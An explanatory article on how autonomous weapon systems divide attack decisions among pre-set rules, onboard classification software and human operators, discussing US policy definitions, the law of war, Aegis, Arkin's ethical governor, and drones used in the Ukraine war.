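# Dividing lethal decisions between pre-set rules, onboard machine judgement and human operators

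## What is a hybrid targeting policy?

A hybrid targeting policy divides a weapon's decisions to attack among pre-set rules, onboard judgement and a human operator. Pre-set rules are the limits and permissions that people fix before they activate the weapon. In onboard judgement, the weapon's own software classifies what its sensors detect. The operator supervises the weapon, often from a distance, and decides the cases that the system refers to them. The phrase is a description rather than an established legal category, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on the subject, does not use it.

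Weapons in service already combine pre-set rules, onboard machine judgement and human operators. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. It says they mostly use these weapons where there are no civilians, and almost always have an operator watching in real time who can step in.

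### An invented example

Suppose a warship is patrolling a busy strait. Its defensive system has radar, cameras and guns, and software that can aim and fire the guns. Before the watch begins, the commander switches the system on for a set area and number of hours, with a list of the targets it may attack on its own. Later, the sensors detect a missile coming in low and fast, a small aircraft that does not identify itself, and a fishing boat that has turned towards the ship.

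The system fires at the missile under a pre-set rule. Months earlier, people decided that it may fire at any object whose speed, height and course fit the target profile of an anti-ship missile. A target profile is the general description, in terms a sensor can detect, that an object must match before the weapon may attack it. Hardly any civilian object moves like an anti-ship missile, and a missile does not become something else in flight.

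The aircraft might be an attack drone or a private plane off its course, so the software has to classify it. It compares the aircraft's radar return, image and flight path with known examples, then reports a class and a confidence figure. Suppose that, under the commander's rules, the system fires if the software reports an attack drone with confidence above a set threshold, holds fire if it reports a civil aircraft, and refers the case to the operator if the confidence figure is intermediate.

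The software may correctly identify the boat as a fishing boat, with high confidence, but that doesn't establish whether the crew are fishing, have lost their steering, or are bringing explosives alongside. The policy therefore refers every small crewed boat to the operator, who can try the radio, ask a lookout, or call the commander. The policy must also specify whether the operator has approval (no attack until the operator agrees) or a veto (the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it), and set a default action in case no answer comes.

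The division is less clean than the example suggests. The missile rule works only if a sensor measures speed and course correctly, and the operator sees the boat largely through the system's own display. The cases differ in how and when the targeting question is settled. People settled it for the missile when they wrote the profile, software settles it for the aircraft during the mission, and the operator settles it for the boat. Onboard "judgement" here means only classification. The ICRC objects even to the word "decision" for what such a weapon does, because it holds that the decision to launch and carry out an attack is always a human one.

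### From detection to attack

Armed forces call the steps leading to an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the "kill chain". *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists the functions in this sequence that US designers have automated over the decades: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking selected targets, timing the shot, and guiding the munition to the target. The sequence can be simplified to five steps, which give each decision-maker different opportunities to influence the attack.

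| Step | Pre-set rules | Onboard judgement | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Fix the area and hours of the search | Separates real objects from waves, weather and noise | Rarely acts |
| Track | Set which objects deserve attention | Estimates speed, height and heading | Watches the display |
| Identify | Supply the target profiles | Compares sensor readings with the profiles and attaches a confidence figure | Adds what the sensors lack, such as a radio reply |
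| Select | Permit, forbid or require referral, by type of object | Picks the target where the rules leave room | Decides referred cases |
| Fire and guide | Cap the range and the number of shots | Times the shot and steers the munition | Stops the attack, while time and the link allow |

Pre-set rules apply at every step, but they cover only the situations that the people who wrote them foresaw. The operator has the most influence when the target is selected, and that influence shrinks quickly afterwards. It may end at launch if the munition is "fire-and-forget", meaning that it then homes in on its target by itself.

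Official policy also provides for referral, the passing of a particular case to the operator. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete their engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain further operator input before it continues. This requirement is hard to meet. CNAS describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a US weapon that could search an area for missile launchers and strike whatever matched its library of approved targets. Developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the mission grew. A data link could have let the weapon refer cases to an operator, but it would also have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

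### The usual labels

Public debate mostly sorts weapons by how autonomous they are, and the American categories are a common reference point.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still perform tasks such as finding, tracking and homing in on targets by itself. A specific target group is a discrete collection, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than all tanks of a given model. CNAS describes the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle with its own sensors. The Pentagon counts even this weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

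The Department of Defense defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped "human", but the glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". According to CNAS, the practical difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it.

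An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* counts as an autonomous weapon because it can select and engage targets unaided, but it is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, air and missile defence systems from the 1980s, have automatic modes of this sort for raids too large for human operators to handle.

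Writers also use looser phrases about a "loop" alongside these terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. The match is rough because CNAS uses "in the loop" for a weapon that performs a task and then waits for a person to act before continuing. A fire-and-forget missile does not wait for human input after launch, yet the directive classes it as semi-autonomous.

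Many people also wrongly believe that US policy requires a human in the loop. The Department of Defense instead requires that weapon designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes a four-star general who in 2021 set keeping a human in the loop as his own limit. He thought this was well within existing policy, but a news outlet then reported it as an official requirement. No such requirement existed, and the phrase "human in the loop" appeared in neither the policy at the time nor the 2023 version.

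The terms are even less settled outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, based on sensor readings and a target profile. This definition includes mines, which the US directive expressly excludes.

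### Labels for weapons, policies for cases

All these labels apply to a weapon as a whole. The invented ship's system would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, since it can engage the missile without further input and a person can stop it. That label is correct, but it doesn't show that the same system waits for a human to decide about the fishing boat. US procedure also classifies whole weapons. For senior review, the Department of Defense treats a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. It then exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and other crewed platforms, provided that they engage materiel targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. This is a sensible way to decide who must approve a weapon, but two ships could carry the same equipment under the same label and treat the boat quite differently.

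The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. According to the article, the drones can carry out the whole mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must make the final call on each target the drones find. The drones are therefore capable of autonomy but reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons, because their makers and users have chosen to run them that way.

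In another example from the same article, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The attack looks semi-autonomous because the formation looks like a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, however, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Just Security finds the directive unclear on whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and calls for a tighter definition. A hybrid policy would have to specify in advance, whatever the attack's category, whether drones that find a scattered formation should attack, break off or refer the decision to an operator.

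In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". This is close to the idea of a hybrid policy, though the paper does not specify how to divide the functions.

The term "onboard" also needs to be read loosely, to include software that runs outside the weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that attention has stayed on the drone or munition while the choice of target is moving into command software, which fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many weapons at once. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, since a classification made on a server ashore can be wrong in the same ways as one made inside the drone. They also report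 that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. No new text seems to have appeared by early October, so the definitions above are those of January 2023.

### Three principles of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, applies to an attack whether a pre-set rule, a machine or a human operator decides the case. *Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* means that those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or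 reduce civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

The fishing boat in the strait is hard to classify under the principle of distinction because it is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military objective, whereas a missile is military by nature. Proportionality would matter if the boat were attacking and a ferry lay just behind it. The radio call and the request to the lookout are precautions. The ICRC holds that all three principles require human judgement in context, and that nobody may delegate this judgement to a machine process. States dispute how much human involvement the law requires and when.

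### Standards of comparison

One way of dividing decisions can be better than another in reliability, in speed or in accountability.

Reliability covers two opposite errors. A wrongful engagement is an attack on something that the weapon should not attack, such as a fishing boat with a broken rudder. A missed threat is a real attacker that gets through. A policy of never firing would avoid all wrongful engagements, but it would not fit the Department of Defense glossary, which defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". Human operators also make errors. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification of targets led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. Referring a decision to a person therefore may or may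 not lower the error rate.

Speed is both the time from detection to a final decision and the number of cases the system can decide at once. An operator who had to decide all three cases in the strait might handle the boat well but lose the ship to the missile. A single rule to fire at anything approaching the ship would be fast enough for the missile but would kill the fishermen.

Accountability means that after a wrong attack, investigators can find the people who made the decision, establish what they knew, and hold them responsible. If the operator approves an attack on the boat, investigators can identify the operator and examine when the approval was given and what was on the screen. For the missile, they can trace the decision to the commander who activated the system and the people who wrote the profile. The aircraft is harder, because if it turns out to have been a private plane,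 nobody on the ship decided that that particular aircraft was a drone. Someone ashore chose a confidence threshold, perhaps years before, and the commander accepted it at the start of the watch.

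## What can be decided before the weapon is launched?

Before launch, people can fix what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, which places it must spare, and when it must stop. If the weapon finds its own target, they can't fix which object it will strike. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. Something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not know the exact target, time or place in advance.

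The report sorts controls into three groups. Controls on the weapon's parameters limit its targets, area, duration and effects. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warning signs on land. Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Pre-set rules are mainly controls on the weapon's parameters, though they often rely on the environment too. A mine that reacts to any heavy vehicle is much less dangerous to civilians if a fence keeps them out.

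### What the rules control

The main thing people can set before launch is the *target profile*, which may use heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signature or an image. Boulanin and colleagues are most troubled by profiles of people, then by profiles of vehicles that civilians also drive, and least by profiles of typical military objects, such as tanks. Protection under IHL depends on what people are doing and how they are using an object, and either can change quickly. Because a profile records physical features, one based on heat would not distinguish a soldier who has just surrendered from one who is still fighting.

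Limits on area and duration depend on each other. CNAS describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, never used in combat and later retired. The missile flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. That area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so doubling the time quadruples the area and raises the chance that the missile meets a ship nobody meant to attack.

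A cap on the *number of attacks* limits the damage if the target profile is wrong, because a weapon that can fire repeatedly may make the same mistake each time a similar object appears. In July 2024 a draft text before a United Nations group of governmental experts proposed that states limit the number of engagements, along with the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of the operation. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), by Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, welcomes those limits. The draft would also have required that weapons be unable to change their own mission parameters without human control and judgement.

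Planners can put *protected sites*, such as schools and hospitals, on a no-strike list, along with whole areas where civilians are likely to be. The list is only as accurate as the map used to make it, so it may omit a warehouse that a clinic moved into last week.

Finally, *halt conditions* make the weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set place when it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area or time. The US directive's rule about breaking off or obtaining operator input is one example. According to Paul Scharre's annotations (CNAS, 2023), the 2012 directive said that testing and training must "ensure" this behaviour, while the 2023 revision says that they will "provide sufficient confidence" in it, which he calls a softer requirement. It is arguably also more realistic, since no test programme can try every situation. Article 36 supports such mechanisms but warns against treating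 them as a solution in themselves. A halt condition responds only to events that people listed in advance and that the weapon can detect.

Pre-set limits work best where the surroundings are simple. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979 that held a torpedo and could detect submarines by sound, classify them and attack without further human involvement. CNAS still rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Much of the safety came from the location and friendly crews' knowledge of it, and a similar mine in a shallow, busy strait would have had neither advantage.

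### Aegis, Phalanx and Harpy

Aegis has the most elaborate pre-set rules of the three. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a "total weapon system, from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, explains how crews control Aegis through "doctrine statements". These are if-then rules about radar tracks, the records the system keeps of each object it follows. A statement can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed, course, assigned identity, category (air, surface or subsurface) and reply to an electronic identification signal. A hypothetical statement might treat any fast, low, incoming air track that gives no friendly reply as a probable missile.

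The crew writes the statements before a deployment, using what is known about likely threats in the region. A rule that suits one region may be wrong in another, so the crew should update the statements when the ship moves to a new one, but this relies on someone remembering to do it.

Aegis has an automatic mode, but Montgomery reports that the Navy normally and deliberately requires a person to act before the system attacks. This requirement is set partly by the doctrine statements and partly by a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which enables or disables the missile launchers. The crew can therefore use their choice of statements and the position of the switch to change the same equipment from firing unless a person vetoes it to firing only if a person approves.

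Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), lists it as a component of the Aegis combat system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes it among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. A training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, software that combines a ship's sensors and assigns its weapons. The software either recommends that operators engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. The gun's short range and fixed mounting also limit its area of operation, regardless of its software.

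Unlike Phalanx, which stays on its ship, the Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that flies over an area and waits for a target. According to Just Security, it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A radar emission is a fairly narrow target profile, because few objects give off the signal of a military radar. But the signal doesn't show who is standing next to the antenna, or whether the radar sits on a hilltop or a hospital roof. A weapon like the Harpy therefore has to rely on limits on area and duration for much of the constraint that a ship's position places on Phalanx.

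### The ethical governor

Doctrine statements mostly concern what an object is. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried something more ambitious, a set of rules about whether an attack would be lawful. They called their design an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it makes four checks on every lethal action before allowing it:

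1. Is the system confident enough about what the target is? People set the threshold before the mission.
2. Does the attack break any prohibition? Prohibitions encode the laws of war and some mission limits, and a single breach blocks the attack.
3. Does at least one obligation apply? An obligation is a mission rule that requires an attack on this kind of target in this situation.
4. Is there a weapon and firing position that would keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for this target? If there are several, the governor picks the least harmful.

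In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue for an unusual condition, that the mission must require any lethal action and not merely permit it. The robot therefore won't attack a type of target that nobody thought to list, but it could attack a protected object that nobody thought to list as protected if a broadly worded obligation covers it.

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside an area where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. This result depends on how the programmers translated the law. The text attached to the rule forbids attacks *on* cultural property, but the logical formula is stricter and forbids attacks on any target *near* it. A slightly different translation might have permitted the attack.

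In another scenario, a convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a way to strike it that spares both buildings, and allows the attack although the people in the taxi may die. It uses a table that sets five levels of military importance against four levels of civilian harm. The table permits no harm at the lowest level of importance and even "high" harm at the highest. The designers said that these values were purely hypothetical, but whoever fills in the table entirely determines what harm the governor treats as excessive.

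Arkin and colleagues' design also requires the operator to read each obligation and its justification before a mission, and to accept each one by ticking a box. Training covers the prohibitions, and the operator must acknowledge any later change to these in writing. The system may not learn new rules during a mission.

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, only a human may override a prohibition that blocks an attack, and only after the system warns the operator and the operator explicitly accepts responsibility. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who considered whether soldiers may break the laws of war in the face of "imminent catastrophe". An operator might also reasonably use the override where the formula is stricter than the law. But a human override doesn't make an unlawful attack lawful, and a design that offers one needs some way to tell these two uses apart afterwards.

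Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his architecture. The simulations show that a computer can apply such rules consistently once it has the facts, but they don't test whether it can get them, because the designers assumed sensors would eventually identify targets accurately enough.

### Rules fed by learned estimates

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, addresses where the facts come from. Its framework joins two kinds of software, so it is a hybrid in a narrower sense than a hybrid targeting policy. One part, which learns from data, lists the possible attacks, predicts the results of each with probabilities, and scores those results for military advantage and civilian harm. The other part applies explicit legal tests to the scores, so a person can check which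 test an attack passed or failed.

The test for proportionality is a ratio. If *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians and *MA* the expected military advantage, an attack is lawful only if

*IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ *p*

where *p* is the point at which harm becomes excessive. Another test minimises harm by choosing the option with the lowest ratio. Further tests cover weapons treaties, the commander's goals, and the duty to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The software then ranks whatever survives by military advantage. The framework calls for renewed checks until the "execution moment", after which nobody can undo the attack.

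Suppose *p*, the highest lawful ratio of expected harm to advantage, is 0.25. An attack with an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2, so it is lawful. If the software had scored the advantage at 7, the ratio would have been about 0.29 and the attack unlawful. Now add an alternative with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 4. Its ratio of 0.25 is also lawful, but the first attack ranks higher under the minimisation test even though it does twice the harm. Kwik and colleagues justify this by noting that the law lets commanders consider whether a less harmful option would sacrifice too much of the military aim. Another lawyer could read the same duty as favouring the alternative. Using expected harm is also a choice, because it treats two certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of twenty deaths as the same harm of 2.

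Human annotators would score a large set of example results for harm and advantage, and a statistical model would learn to score new ones in the same way. Kwik and colleagues accept that this model may be opaque. They point out that the law sets no rigid method for making these estimates, and that human commanders make them subjectively too. The opacity is still a weakness in the proposal, because the legal test is easy to inspect but relies on the model's scores. Investigators can ask a commander why a bridge seemed so valuable, but they may be unable to find out why a neural network scored it so highly.

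Both designs keep the legal rules explicit. Arkin's excludes opaque machine learning from its ethical components and assumes accurate perception, whereas the Kwik framework allows machine learning to supply the facts and the values. Arkin's design assigns the override to a human, while the Kwik framework leaves open whether a person or a machine performs each test. The Kwik framework comes from a position paper, and its authors have not built or verified the system. They concede that some tasks, such as distinguishing combatants from civilians, may remain very difficult, and they expect earlier success with others, such as telling military from civilian aircraft.

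### How far the case for rules holds

One advantage of pre-set rules is that people can read and debate them before they are used, which they can't do with a snap decision in combat. They can also write the rules with lawyers present and without the time pressure of an incoming missile. If an attack is wrong, investigators can trace it to named people, as with the missile rule on the hypothetical warship.

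The claim about inspection is true of single rules but less true of many rules together. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found a lack of trust in the automatic mode, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interacted in the system's logic, and partly because the radar can report objects that do not exist or miss ones that do, especially near a coast. Any officer may be able to check a single plainly worded statement, but the crew may still be unable to predict how forty statements together will handle a doubtful radar return.

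The case for deciding in advance is stronger when time is short. Montgomery opens with an invented attack in which a destroyer's crew has less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit, and the requirement for human permission dooms the ship. Montgomery tells the story to argue for more trust in machines, and it is not evidence that automatic fire would have saved the ship. But nobody can weigh a case properly in five seconds, so any careful thought about that attack has to come earlier.

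Traceability also has limits. Arkin and colleagues spread responsibility across the person who writes a rule, the person who translates it into code, and the operator and commander who accept it. Investigators can then identify the people involved, though this doesn't settle who is legally liable. Acceptance can also become a formality. An operator who accepts thirty obligations in quick succession leaves a clear record but may have given little thought to any of them.

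Analysts disagree about how much this early work should count. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues also want safeguards at every stage, from design onwards, but insist that earlier human involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, where users can judge a particular attack in its context. The difference matters most for words like "excessive", because people can't know the civilian harm or the military advantage in any detail before they know which attack it will be.

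Facts also change after launch. Civilians can drive into an area that was empty, and soldiers can surrender. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want weapons that operate for long periods to have especially narrow target profiles and tight limits on the area they cover. Such changes are less likely during a shorter mission, but they can still happen.

Objects can also match a target profile by accident. Article 36 gives the example of civilian vehicles that share characteristics with the military vehicles the weapon is meant to attack. This differs from a classifier error because the software may work perfectly. If the profile is "large tracked vehicle with a hot engine", a bulldozer fits it. A narrower profile would exclude the bulldozer, but it might also exclude a tank that is camouflaged or has damaged bodywork. Whoever writes the profile therefore has to weigh wrongful engagements against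 missed threats before anyone has seen a target.

### The scattered tanks

In Just Security's example, the tanks scatter before the drone swarm arrives. Whether the original authorisation still covers each tank depends first on what the commander authorised.

Perhaps the order covered those particular tanks. In principle, it then still applies to each of them after they scatter, but a drone has to establish that the tank below it is one of the originals. A profile can only match the tank's model. Unless something tracked the tanks continuously for the 20 minutes before the drones arrived, the link between this tank and the formation is a guess.

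Alternatively, the order may have covered any enemy tank of that type in a set area for a set time, whether or not it belonged to the formation. The commander has then chosen a class of target instead of a specific target group, and Just Security doubts that "any armored vehicle" would be specific enough for a semi-autonomous weapon. According to the article, hunting for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement even within the area where the brigade sent the swarm.

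The area may also be large. If the tanks can drive at 20 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres of their starting point, a circle of about 140 square kilometres. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon judged too risky to field, could search a similar area of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres).

Even if the drones could identify a tank as part of the original formation, part of the authorisation would be out of date. The commander judged proportionality for a formation in a known place. Tanks that seek cover may well find it beside houses, so the expected harm to civilians may have gone up. The military advantage may have gone down, because a single tank hiding behind a barn is less of a threat than a formation on the move. The tank is still a military objective, but nobody has weighed the expected civilian harm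 against the military advantage of attacking it in its new location.

The original order is therefore better read as not covering each scattered tank individually. It could do so only if the commander had foreseen the scattering and accepted a search for single tanks, with limits on area and time and some means of checking for civilians nearby. Otherwise the order needs a halt condition. For example, the drones may attack only while the tanks remain within a set distance of one another, and must otherwise break off or refer the case. An enemy who learns of such a condition can defeat the attack by scattering, which gives commanders a reason to write the broader order from the start.

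## What can the machine on board judge, and how reliably?

A drone that reaches the scattered tanks may have to keep one tank in view and steer towards it, tell a tank from a bulldozer, or pick one tank out of several. It may also have to recognise that a crew has climbed out with raised hands, or that a family is sheltering behind the vehicle. Following, recognising, choosing and judging context differ greatly in difficulty, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another, although people often call them all "AI targeting".

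### Following a target that a person chose

In the simplest case, an operator marks an object on a screen and the software keeps the weapon pointed at it. The software doesn't need to identify the object, only to track where it has moved since the last image. Just Security describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition that could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its data link. Operators did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that someone has already defined.

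The public evidence is best for this task, but even here it is easy to overestimate the software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* recounts an interview with an operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, who said that an AI feature takes over in the final approach. The Lancet's maker also credits it with hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the flight path in footage of one such strike looked more like human steering.

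A tracking error can also undo a human decision. If the tank an operator chose passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the software may track the tractor instead.

### Recognising a type of object

Older weapons recognise targets by fixed rules, like the rule for the missile in the strait. Newer software often uses a neural network, which learns from example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 SIPRI study that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and another 50 used automatic recognition only to advise an operator, who decided.

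How hard it is to recognise a target depends largely on what else the weapon might see. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judges that a drone could feasibly recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look so different from their surroundings. But both armies in Ukraine also move soldiers in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to pick out unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in. This is an analyst's assessment, not a test result, but it is plausible because a van carrying soldiers looks the same from outside as one carrying goods.

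Neural networks also make mistakes that people would not. The ICRC gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which may then recognise cats only on chairs, or detect a cat where there is only an empty chair. A network trained to recognise tanks from photographs of muddy training grounds might rely partly on the mud, and its developers might not notice until it had to identify tanks on dry ground.

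Developers can make a recogniser more cautious, which reduces wrongful engagements but increases missed threats. Self-driving cars have the same trade-off. Some have braked suddenly for hazards that did not exist, and in a fatal accident in 2018 a car failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake.

### Choosing among objects

Suppose the software has correctly recognised three tanks and a radar vehicle. To choose between them, it needs a ranking set by people, who may have programmed it to prefer radars, the nearest object, or the object it recognises with the highest confidence. A computer can easily apply such a ranking, but the ranking can leave out facts that matter, such as that the nearest tank is parked against a house.

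There is little public evidence about this task. CSIS reports that Russia's V2U drone selects targets independently in combat. It also says that since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms whose drones divide up tasks and take over from one another. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to could not confirm any use.

Outside observers also have trouble judging a drone's choice of target, because they can see which object it hit but usually not which objects it passed over or why.

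### Judging context

No public trial appears to have shown that a weapon can reliably recognise surrender, injury or the presence of civilians in combat. The ICRC explains that this differs from ordinary recognition because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently, or move towards the enemy in search of medical help.

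Better cameras would help with some of this, but they would not settle what a gesture means. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Developers labelling training images of white flags would have to choose between these meanings. In other cases, legal protection depends on motive, which a camera cannot see. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps protection if the motive is profit, but loses it for as long as the theft is meant to help the enemy.

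Recognition software can help judge whether civilians are present. It can count people in an open street but not in a cellar, and a count doesn't establish who is a civilian.

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose that developers assess each autonomous function separately instead of giving the whole weapon a single label. For a system that recognises people, they suggest testing whether it can tell that a person is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action, whether it can assess the surroundings, and whether it still works when people disguise themselves. These are sensible tests, but the paper doesn't report any results.

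Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the fair comparison is with people, who also misread surrenders. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, made this argument in 2013 and added that human conduct "is not always a very high standard". Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The reply is fair, but nobody can measure how machines compare with people while the machine's error rate is unknown. It might also be useful for a weapon to hold fire at a few unmistakable signs, such as raised empty hands, even if it missed many others. That would guard against some errors, but it would not justify letting the weapon judge surrender by itself.

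### V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published a description of the V2U on 9 June 2025. HUR had first noticed the drone at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets autonomously.

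CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U drone. It cites Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, which found a capable onboard computer but not the communication parts an operator would need to control them. It also cites the drones' behaviour, including flight where jamming blocks signals.

Other accounts conflict with part of this. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile phone network, and Calibre Defence reports that HUR says a pilot can fly the drone. Different batches may carry different equipment, which would explain the conflict, but that is a guess. If some V2Us have a link, an attack by one of them could have involved a human pilot.

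The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), draws on Ukrainian press articles about drones that injured people at a market. Even if the injuries happened as reported, they don't show why the drones hit civilians. The software may have mistaken a market stall for a military vehicle, a pilot may have steered the drone, or the Russians may have launched it at the market deliberately. Nearly everything public about the V2U comes from Ukraine, which can examine the wreckage but is at war with Russia.

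### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. According to *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, pilots in Kyiv guided 117 drones over mobile phone networks. In another UNN report, the head of the SBU says that each operator was assigned a specific aircraft to attack.

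Software had a supporting role. The defence publisher Janes quotes the SBU as saying that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that the warhead went off on contact with "a specifically designated target". Janes thinks operators probably steered the final approach by hand. *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, mentions unconfirmed reports that developers trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that it could find the bombers' weak spots.

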